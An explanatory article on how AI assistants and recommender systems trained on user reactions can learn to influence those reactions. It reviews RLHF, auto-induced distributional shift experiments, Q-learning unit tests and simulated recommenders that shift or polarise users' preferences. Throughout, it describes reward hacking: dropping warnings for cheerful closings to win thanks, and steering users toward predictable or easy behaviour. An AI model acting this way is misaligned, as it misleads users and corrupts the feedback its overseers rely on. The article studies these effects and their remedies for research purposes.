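# AI assistants that influence the user reactions they are trained on

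## How a user's reaction becomes a training label, and why the assistant can influence it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that a company has trained to answer people in conversation. Much of that training relies on labels that mark replies as good or bad. The model learns from these labels which replies to produce more often. At first, companies mostly paid people to supply the labels. Some companies now also derive them from users' reactions, such as thanking the assistant, pressing a thumbs-up button, asking for another version, correcting a mistake or leaving.

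A user's reaction depends on how good the reply was, but also on its tone, which doubts it mentions, and whether the user feels the problem is solved. The reply therefore helps cause the reaction that later serves as its grade, so training can favour replies that get good reactions without being better answers. Researchers first studied this problem in toy environments and simulations, and since 2025 companies have described versions of it in products with real users.

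### Labels from hired annotators

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it will not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how the contractors would judge a reply to a given prompt. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm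 adjusted the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable.

Training can derive numerical scores from rankings alone by using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two replies have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula puts the probability that an annotator prefers the first at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' actual choices as closely as possible.

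The method worked very well. The contractors preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. But the score only approximates the judgement of 40 people, which in turn only approximates what users want. The concern that a model might influence its grader also predates the use of user signals. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier application of the same idea, noted that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Unlike annotators, who work from written instructions and usually compare replies to one prompt, users typically see one reply in the middle of a task and don't judge it against a rubric.

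### Why companies also use signals from users

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Lambert puts the cost of serious data collection from annotators at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and cites a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller example. The data also become outdated, because training works best on replies from the current model or a closely related one. Users, by contrast, react to the current model's replies all day at no extra charge.

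Users also bring their own tasks. Drawing on work at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that expert annotators who follow predefined guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Some users also know things an annotator could hardly know. For example, a programmer who runs the suggested code and pastes back the error message has tested the reply. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) see the usual practice of discarding such messages as a missed opportunity.

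Researchers disagree about how much information users' messages hold, because earlier work found them too noisy to help much. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by asking two models to revise replies with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked an AI judge to choose between the two revisions. The judge picked the one that had fixed the problem just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The figures from real conversations are less reliable, since the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators there, though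 it agreed well on errors the researchers had planted. Even so, the case for listening to users is strong, especially when their complaints spell out what went wrong, because these hold far more information than a bare plus or minus.

A user signal is any action by a user that a company turns into a label. The main ones are:

- Ratings: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart emoji, a written comment, or a choice between two replies shown side by side.
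- The wording of the next message, which may contain thanks, a correction, or the same question put differently.
- Regeneration, the user's request for another version of the same reply. Companies often read it as a sign of dissatisfaction.
- Staying or leaving. The user may carry on the conversation, close the tab, or come back the next day.

Little of the feedback users give is positive. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) manually reviewed 223 conversations and found 101 pieces of explicit feedback, of which only 9 were positive. Their explanation is that correcting the assistant helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it doesn't.

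A company can convert signals into labels by a fixed rule, such as one point for thanks, or it can train a reward model to predict the signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained such models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For most signals, Meta trained a classifier on logged conversations, with each reply labeled 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it did not. One classifier estimated the chance that the user would write again within ten minutes. Another estimated the chance of a thumbs-up, using labels that recorded whether the user gave one but not why.

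Meta also used conversations from each released model to train the next, through 15 versions. This is a closed loop, in which a deployed model's conversations supply the labels for its successor. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described a much faster loop that produces a new version every five hours. Fresh data seem to help. When Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic rather than from older versions, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher.

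### Two routes from the reply to the reward

Let $x$ be the prompt together with the conversation so far, $y$ the assistant's reply, $u$ the user's reaction, and $r(u)$ the number that the company assigns to that reaction. Training on user signals tries to maximise the expected value of $r(u)$:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y)}\,[\,r(u)\,]$$

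Here $\pi$ is the assistant, which gives each possible reply a probability, and $P$ describes how users react. The reply $y$ does not appear inside $r$. It affects the reward only by changing the odds of each reaction, and it can do so by two routes. One is the quality of the answer, $q$. The other is the user's readiness to react well, $m$, which covers mood, trust, and the belief that the matter is settled. Write $V(q, m)$ for the expected reward at a given quality and readiness. Replacing one reply with another then changes the reward by

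$$V(q', m') - V(q, m) = \big[V(q', m) - V(q, m)\big] + \big[V(q', m') - V(q', m)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from a better answer to a user in the same frame of mind. The second is the gain from a readier user, given the same answer. A log of reactions shows only the total. The standard update in reinforcement learning uses nothing else either: it raises the probability of each sampled reply in proportion to the $r(u)$ that the reply earned, and contains no term for how the reply earned it. A reward model fitted to reactions inherits the same mixture. (Researchers who draw the two routes as arrows in a causal diagram can try to reward one and not the other.)

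Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, draw a similar distinction for predictive models whose predictions affect the people they are about. Such a model can score well because it fits current conditions (learning) or because its deployment moves people toward behaviour that is easier to predict (steering). *Performative Power* (2022) extends the distinction from prediction to optimisation objectives in general. Saying that an assistant steers its users means that its replies shift their reactions and that training has favoured the replies that do, without implying that the assistant intends this.

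An invented example shows how much a small change of wording could affect the average label. Suppose a company labels a reply +1 if the user thanks the assistant, −1 if the user regenerates the reply, and 0 otherwise. Users ask for help with a calculation. One reply works through it and ends by flagging a doubtful step; 10% of users thank the assistant and 12% regenerate, so the average label is −0.02. Another reply gives the same working but replaces the warning with a cheerful "glad that's solved"; 25% thank the assistant and 6% regenerate, so the average label is +0.19.

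If the assistant writes the cheerful version with probability $p$ and the cautious one otherwise, its expected reward is $-0.02 + 0.21p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so training favours the cheerful version until the assistant stops giving the warning. The cheerful answer is no better, and the user is worse off if the doubtful step is wrong. Reweighting the signals would not help, because the cheerful version gets more thanks and fewer regenerations, so any scheme that rewards thanks and penalises regenerations would rank it first. More data would not help either. After a thousand conversations with each version, the standard error of the 0.21 gap would already be about 0.02, and further conversations would only make the estimate of the same wrong preference more precise.

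In Meta's traffic, according to Nie and colleagues, users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, so the model trained to predict thumbs-up scored wordy answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good-night wishes are common. A satisfied user may do so when leaving whatever the last message says, but a classifier trained on the logs would still learn to score farewells highly. An assistant can therefore raise its score either by influencing users' reactions or by producing text that merely accompanied good reactions in the past. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. Nie and colleagues concluded that their user-signal models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, and used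 them only to help select training examples.

An assistant can work through the user's readiness without hacking the reward. A nervous beginner may want encouragement as much as the answer, and a company may decide that warmth is part of the service. Problems arise when the optimisation is strong. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that pushing up a proxy typically improves the thing it stands for at first, and later makes it worse. It mentions signals such as re-rolled replies and closed tabs as a possible remedy for the gap between annotators and users, but adds that reinforcement learning, as a strong optimiser, tends to exploit whatever reward function it is given.

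### Three kinds of influence

In the calculation example, the wording of a reply influences the user's reaction to that reply. Replies can also change the user's later habits and preferences. Someone who has read cheerful closings for months may stop checking the working. Replies can also influence which users stay. People who valued the warnings may leave, and the company would then collect labels only from users who did not miss them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study both of these later effects as auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a system's future inputs or users that its own behaviour causes.

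Lasting influence on preferences is the hardest kind to judge, because users may approve of it once their preferences have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries satisfies her more than reminding her of them. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She would then give the assistant excellent ratings, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

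Influence over the user's immediate reaction raises fewer philosophical puzzles than other kinds of influence, but it is the easiest for training to produce because it takes no planning. Suppose a system's objective is the sum of its rewards over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(u_t)$, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A myopic learner is a system trained only on the reward for its current step, so $\gamma = 0$. If a reply changes the user's habits next month, only next month's rewards are affected, so myopic training does not reinforce that effect. But the user's reaction to the current reply determines the current reward. A system can therefore learn to influence that reaction without foresight or a model of the user, as long as some wordings draw better reactions than others and training makes those wordings more frequent. Meta's chat training was myopic in roughly this sense,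 since Nie and colleagues held the earlier conversation fixed and optimised only the final reply.

Myopia gives less protection against slower kinds of influence than the formula suggests. For example, if a company labels today's reply by whether the user returns tomorrow, the reply's effect on the user's habits counts toward the "current" reward, so even a learner with $\gamma = 0$ can gain from influencing those habits. Carroll and colleagues add that shortening the horizon can introduce other incentives for influence while removing the long-range ones. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system may also change people's preferences without having any incentive to do so.

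In a closed loop, the company then retrains the model on data from the resulting users and their habits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining can settle on a model that is the best available for the data its own deployment generates. They compare this outcome to an echo chamber. The company sees no reason in the data to change the model, even if a different model would have done better with the users it would have had.

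## The 2020 experiments on auto-induced distribution shift

Suppose a news site uses a program to predict which article each visitor will click, and judges the program by its accuracy. The program can become more accurate by predicting better, or because its recommendations change the visitors so that their clicks are easier to predict. In their 2020 paper, Krueger and colleagues start from this example and regard changing the visitors as cheating, because the program alters its task instead of solving it. They add that the same problem can arise whenever training uses human feedback. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already raised the issue at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. In the 2020 paper, they named the phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift and tested which training methods exploit it.

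A recommender's data follow a distribution $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the type of user who turns up and $y$ is what that user clicks. The recommender can change either factor. A change in $P(x)$, called covariate shift, is a change in who the users are. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. A change in $P(y \mid x)$, called concept shift, is a change in what a given user wants. For example, psychologists have found that seeing a false news story once makes people more likely to believe it. Seeing it presumably also makes them more interested in similar stories.

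Neither kind of shift is bad in itself. A collision-warning system that works well makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake, and it changes its future data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. By contrast, Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk looked low because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the prediction to treat them less would harm them.

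The paper's main distinction is between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour it favours would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the training method can learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the news example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable visitors is present as soon as some visitors are harder to predict than others. Training that scores each prediction separately hides this incentive, because a visitor's departure affects only later scores. A training process that compares several recommenders after each has spent a month with its own audience can reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

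Hiding an incentive from a system is attractive because nobody can write a reward that correctly accounts for every side effect. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, since people also change their minds for good reasons. But designers may not realise that an incentive is present, or that only a detail of the training method hides it. A seemingly harmless change to the method could then alter the system's behaviour.

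### Two unit tests

A learner that ignores an incentive in a realistic system may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive its training reveals. A learner passes either test if it does what gives the best result on the current step, and fails if it accepts a worse result now to make conditions easier later.

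In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error of the guesses. The environment draws both numbers at random around zero. Call them $a$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $b$, with variance 1. If the learner's guess for $b$ is above 0.5, the variance of $a$ drops to zero on the next step, which makes $a$ perfectly predictable. The expected squared error of a guess $v$ for $b$ is

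$$\mathbb{E}[(v - b)^2] = 1 + v^2$$

so the best guess for the current step is always zero. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and takes $\sigma^2$ off the next one. Whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25, a learner that keeps guessing too high does better in the long run than one that predicts honestly.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see. The rewards are:

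| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives half a point more than cooperating. But a learner that always defects stays in the top row and gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by a full point, so it is worthwhile for any learner that weights the next step's reward by a factor $\gamma$ above 1/2. A myopic learner, with $\gamma = 0$, should defect every time, which counts as passing. Despite its name, "cooperating" stands for the behaviour the designers don't want, such as a recommender showing a reader a poorly chosen article today because it will make the reader more predictable tomorrow.

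### Selection among learners

With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. In the game, this training used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, with $\gamma$ set to zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every $T$ steps, it ranks the learners by their latest score, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The researchers kept the inner training as myopic as before and did not change the loss or the rewards, yet learners in large populations now often failed both tests. Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually far-sighted learner, and with shorter intervals between selections, which allow more rounds of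 selection.

The researchers propose that one cause is the longer time-scale of the outer process compared with the inner training. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer version of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Learners then cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, so that the total included the later benefit of an earlier move.

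Population-based training produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, when selection depends on the reward from a single step, so a longer horizon cannot explain this result. The other proposed cause is correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier move. Selection therefore favours cooperators even though it doesn't take future rewards into account.

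Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0, with selection after every step and no inner training. If one learner switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and selection copies it over one of the cooperators. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the last move in its environment was cooperation, but the original defector earns −1/2. If we continue under the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the three remaining cooperators earn 0, and selection replaces the defectors one at a time. A learner that has just been turned into a cooperator earns −1 on its first step, but selection only overwrites it with another cooperator. Within a few steps all five cooperate again, just as they would if the outer process maximised long-run reward.

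### Cooperation without an outer process

Correlation can mislead a single learner too. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it on the game with no outer process and no weight on the future, and had it choose at random 10% of the time. If the learner's last move were equally likely to be either action, the estimates would be the averages of the columns in the table, which are 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so defecting would have the higher estimate. But the learner tends to repeat its last action. It mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which gives −1/2. Cooperating therefore ends up with the higher estimate.

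The learner doesn't cooperate steadily. During a run of cooperation, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the learner's estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting, receives −1/2 several times, and switches back. In 3 of the 5 runs the paper shows in detail, the learner cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

That figure overstates how often Q-learning fails. Across all 30 runs, 10 learners cooperated most of the time, with both estimates staying near −0.07, and the other 20 settled on defection. The failures also depended on how the learners started. Each learner began with one invented memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −1/2, and with its initial "last move" set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the learner always ended up defecting. But once cooperation began, it persisted even in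 runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

Later theory makes the result look less like an accident of the set-up. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player can keep two dollars or put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. The learners' estimates become linked because they tend to cooperate together and defect together, so neither collects much evidence about what happens when only one of them defects. For learners that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove, using a continuous-time approximation, that everything depends on how often the learners choose at random. Above the threshold

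$$\underline{\varepsilon}(g) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

they always end up defecting. Below it, some starting estimates lead to defection, while others lead to cooperation at least half the time.

The threshold does not depend on $\gamma$, so the result also covers learners that ignore the future, although the paper's own simulations used $\gamma = 0.9$. Apart from a change of scale, the four rewards in the table above are the same game with $g = 4/3$. This puts the threshold at about 0.29, well above the 0.1 that Krueger and colleagues used, so according to the theory the outcome should depend on the start, as they observed. The match is suggestive but not exact, because a learner playing against its own last move isn't quite the same as two learners playing at once. Banchio and Mantegazza also found that learners do not fall into the cycle if they update their estimates for every action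 at the same speed, including actions they rarely take.

A more general result explains why the cooperating learners kept switching. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its current action. They proved that if a learner of this type keeps exploring, it cannot settle on a policy under which some other action would earn more reward. Under constant cooperation, defecting would earn more reward, so the learner can return to cooperating but cannot settle on it.

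### The toy news recommender

The unit tests show that an incentive can come to light, but in them the "user" is a single number. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts one in the top position, and the user clicks on something. The user then changes in two ways. Loyalty to the site rises or falls according to how interesting that type of user found the top article, which affects who turns up next. Interest in the top article's topic always goes up a little, at the expense of other topics. In symbols, if users of type $x$ have loyalty $g_x$ and interest $W_{x,k}$ in topic $k$, showing topic $k$ leads to

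$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,k}, \qquad W_{x,k} \leftarrow W_{x,k} + 0.003$$

after which the simulation rescales that type's interests to a fixed overall length.

Each trial had 20 learners, all starting with the same users. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps, and 20 without it, using the same random seeds. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and quicker to learn. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

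The researchers built this simulation so that any recommender changes its users, and they tested whether selection increases the change. Because a more accurate recommender might cause more change simply by learning faster, they compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, but with more change above 60%, both in who the users were and in what they wanted. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. If so, researchers could easily miss the problem in early tests with weak models.

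This is weak evidence about real news sites, and the researchers call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. The pattern held only when the site began with a roughly even mix of users and when users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The researchers suspect that if interests change too quickly, learners have to keep adapting to them, which prevents selection from rewarding influence.

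### Context swapping

As a remedy, the paper proposes context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner makes one move in one copy, collects its reward, and goes to the next copy, while another learner takes its place. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before selection. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the full point it creates goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so cooperating now helps a competing learner and lowers the cooperator's own rank.

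In both unit tests, swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with only 10 learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked on Q-learning, presumably because a learner's last move no longer determined the conditions it faced. No Q-learner tested with swapping cooperated most of the time.

The method failed in the news recommender. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made the recommenders learn more slowly. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this environment because the copies become less alike as each audience develops its own tastes. A recommender that has adapted to one audience is then moved to another where different articles are best. In the game,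 every copy had the same rules throughout.

An assistant's users are more like the news audiences than the game because they differ from the start. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations is also useful partly because it stays with the same person. Even if swapping worked perfectly, a learner would still get the full reward for a cheerful closing line that wins immediate thanks, because it collects that reward before it moves to another user.

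### Selection among assistants

Companies that build assistants also have an outer selection process. They train several candidates, compare them, often in an A/B test on real users, and release one, which may become the starting point for the next round. Even if the inner training scores each reply separately, the comparison can favour a candidate whose replies have made users easier to please. This can happen without anyone adding it to the objective, just as Krueger and colleagues introduced selection without changing the rewards.

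It is hard to say how strong this pressure is in practice. In the unit tests, population-based training needed large populations and frequent selection, while a company may compare only a handful of candidates at a time. But a comparison on real users can run for days or weeks, long enough for users to form habits, and a longer horizon was enough to produce cooperation in the REINFORCE experiment.

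Comparisons on real users have another weakness, which *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) analyzes for chatbots. A model's replies influence what users ask next, so each model being compared receives different requests. In Li's invented example, two models each have 100 users who ask for a routine email, and the company counts a draft as a success if the user copies it. Both models succeed 90% of the time, but the stronger one writes many more excellent drafts. Users who receive an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who receive an adequate one return with another routine request, and the rest leave. On difficult requests, the stronger model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%.

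The stronger model is therefore at least as good as the weaker one on every type of request, but it still loses. In the second round it gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, and succeeds 72.2% of the time. The weaker model gets 10 difficult requests and 80 routine ones, and succeeds 83.3% of the time. On the weaker model's requests, the stronger one would have been 4.4 points ahead. Its harder mix of requests lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, which leaves it 11.1 points behind. Averaged over both rounds, the weaker model succeeds about 86.7% of the time and the stronger one about 81.1%.

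Li notes that a model could raise its score in the same way by steering users towards easy tasks, for instance by offering simple follow-ups, and treats this as reward hacking. This is covariate shift, as in the news example, but in requests rather than readers. A company can remove the effect by giving both models the same stored requests, but it then learns nothing about how users would respond to the new model. Li recommends reporting success separately for each important type of request. Li's example uses no field data, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

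Pretraining of the language models underneath the assistants looks as myopic as training can be. *Scheming AIs* (2023) cites the Q-learning result as a warning against relying on such appearances, and notes that training on next-fragment prediction also encourages some computation that helps with later fragments. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the more speculative possibility that a model that had learned a principle of cooperating with similar agents might predict the current text less well to make future text more predictable, as in the unit tests. The paper's experiments did not test for this.

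*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by a co-author of the 2020 experiments, proposes running the game on a language model directly. The game was designed to evaluate training methods, so a finished model still has to learn its goal. Explaining the goal in a prompt would make the result depend on the wording, so the author prefers to train the model further on the game, with rewards for the current step only, and see whether it cooperates. The author would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with the model, although the model may just be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. A pass, in which the model doesn't cooperate, would also be hard to interpret, because the training text probably includes the original paper and a capable model might recognise the test.

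## Recommender systems that change what their users want

Recommender systems had this feedback loop years before chat assistants did. A platform such as YouTube or Netflix shows each user a selection of items and trains the next version of its recommender on users' clicks, which are the user signal. The recommender affects this signal because users can only click on what they see, and because what they see may change what they want later, as in the toy news site of the 2020 experiments. Researchers have since studied this second effect in more detailed simulations and in experiments with thousands of real people.

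### Russell's predictability argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible*. He considers a social media algorithm that maximises the probability that users click on what it shows them. In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, he argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to find items they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. In his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*, he described the user's mind as part of the environment that the algorithm learns to modify to increase its reward.

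For example, if a moderate reader clicks on a well-chosen article 30% of the time and a committed partisan 60% of the time, turning the moderate into a partisan doubles the clicks even if the system gets no better at choosing articles. Making users more predictable only helps the platform if they predictably click, since a user who ignores every article is also perfectly predictable.

The argument assumes that recommendations change preferences, that some preferences produce more clicks than others, and that training can discover and exploit the connection. A feed full of extreme content would not prove any of this, because such content may already get more clicks, in which case training would favour it even if nobody's preferences changed.

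### Preferences on a circle

The training horizon matters here. Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but platforms have increasingly used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over longer periods. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two approaches on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences, and each item, as a direction on a circle. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If $s(x)$ is the share of item type $x$ in the feed and $u$ is the user's current preference, the user picks $x$ with probability

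$$P(x) \propto s(x)\,e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that the user picks favourites more reliably. The researchers made $\beta$ depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a much higher peak of 4 at 270°. Users who come to prefer content near 270° are therefore more predictable and more engaged, as in Russell's argument. They also have to pick something at every step, which removes the problem of the user who predictably ignores everything.

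All users started with preferences around 130°. The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic model in which people drift toward tastes that will be convenient to have. The simulated users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, so a feed full of one kind of content makes it convenient to start liking that kind.

A real platform records clicks but not preferences, and the same clicks can have different causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, the first because he is interested in politics and the second because his friends appear in the photos. An article on federal politics would probably interest only the first.

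Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer preferences from behaviour, using 7,500 simulated ten-step histories. The network takes a user's past feeds and choices and outputs a probability for each possible current preference. The formula above turns these probabilities into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers used the network to simulate the user. They sampled a choice from its prediction, added it to the history, had the new recommender produce another feed, and repeated the process.

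The network estimated users' preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how those preferences change. However, the designers must supply the formula for how users choose, because many different preferences could explain the same clicks. In the simulation, a moderately wrong formula barely affected the results, but larger errors in the formula made them worse.

The long-horizon recommender, with $\gamma = 0.99$, moved users far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender, with $\gamma = 0$, moved them in the same direction but much less. When users saw random items instead, most drifted in the other direction, toward 80°. Myopic training therefore removed the incentive to change users' preferences, but the recommender still changed them as a side effect.

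### Safe shifts and what the penalty costs

Engagement cannot reveal this problem because users may be content with their changed preferences, as the hypothetical Alice is with her bad diet. Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes that they trust, called safe shifts, and flag any recommender whose effect on preferences departs far from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. The two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. Ideally, the natural shift would describe someone who could see all the content and choose freely, and random items are a practical substitute.

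They measure the distance from a baseline by taking the items that the user actually chose and scoring them twice:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

The first term is how much the user likes the items now, and the second is how much the same user would have liked them with the baseline preferences. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose preferences have moved there, but about −0.77 to one whose preferences are still at 130°.

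The penalty subtracts these distances from the engagement score. Write $E$ for engagement under current preferences, and $E_0$ and $E_{\text{rnd}}$ for the value of the same items under initial and natural preferences. With a weight of one third on each distance, the objective becomes

$$E - \tfrac{1}{3}(E - E_0) - \tfrac{1}{3}(E - E_{\text{rnd}}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(E + E_0 + E_{\text{rnd}})$$

The recommender then has to find items that would suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with a random feed. These are the equal weights that the researchers used. Their results, with all scores computed from the users' true preferences, were:

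| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but it did so with items that users would on balance not have liked if their preferences had stayed the same. The penalty cut its engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree. The penalised system falls only about 8% short of the ordinary myopic recommender, so most of the lost engagement is what long-horizon training had added.

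A platform would have to rely on estimated preferences instead. When the researchers used the network both to train and to evaluate the recommenders, it still ranked the penalised one above the unpenalised one. But it overrated the unpenalised one, estimating a total of 7.17 across the three scores when the true total was 3.36. This error is dangerous because a company using the estimates would have known which system was worse but not how bad it was.

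The baselines have problems too. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system tied to an old model of someone's preferences would serve them badly if they developed an interest in politics on their own. The random recommender allows for such changes, but the drift toward 80° shows that it isn't neutral. Deciding which preferences should count also raises formal difficulties. A platform can at least test a random feed on real people. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian video platform with about 200 million users, in which randomised content replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million of them. The experiment measured behaviour, especially interactions with toxic posts about minorities, so a platform would still have to infer preferences from the results.

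### Polarising users first and profiting later

In the circle simulation, much of the change could happen while the recommender showed users things they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans designed a case in which the recommender has to give up clicks now to gain more later. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets one point per click. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on each source. For instance, a "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for each of the others. The recommender sees only how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked.

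The simulation also has a rule for polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a factor that averages more than 1, capping the probability at 75%. The same happens to right-wing users who see left-wing items, while centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, though they stress that it is a great simplification.

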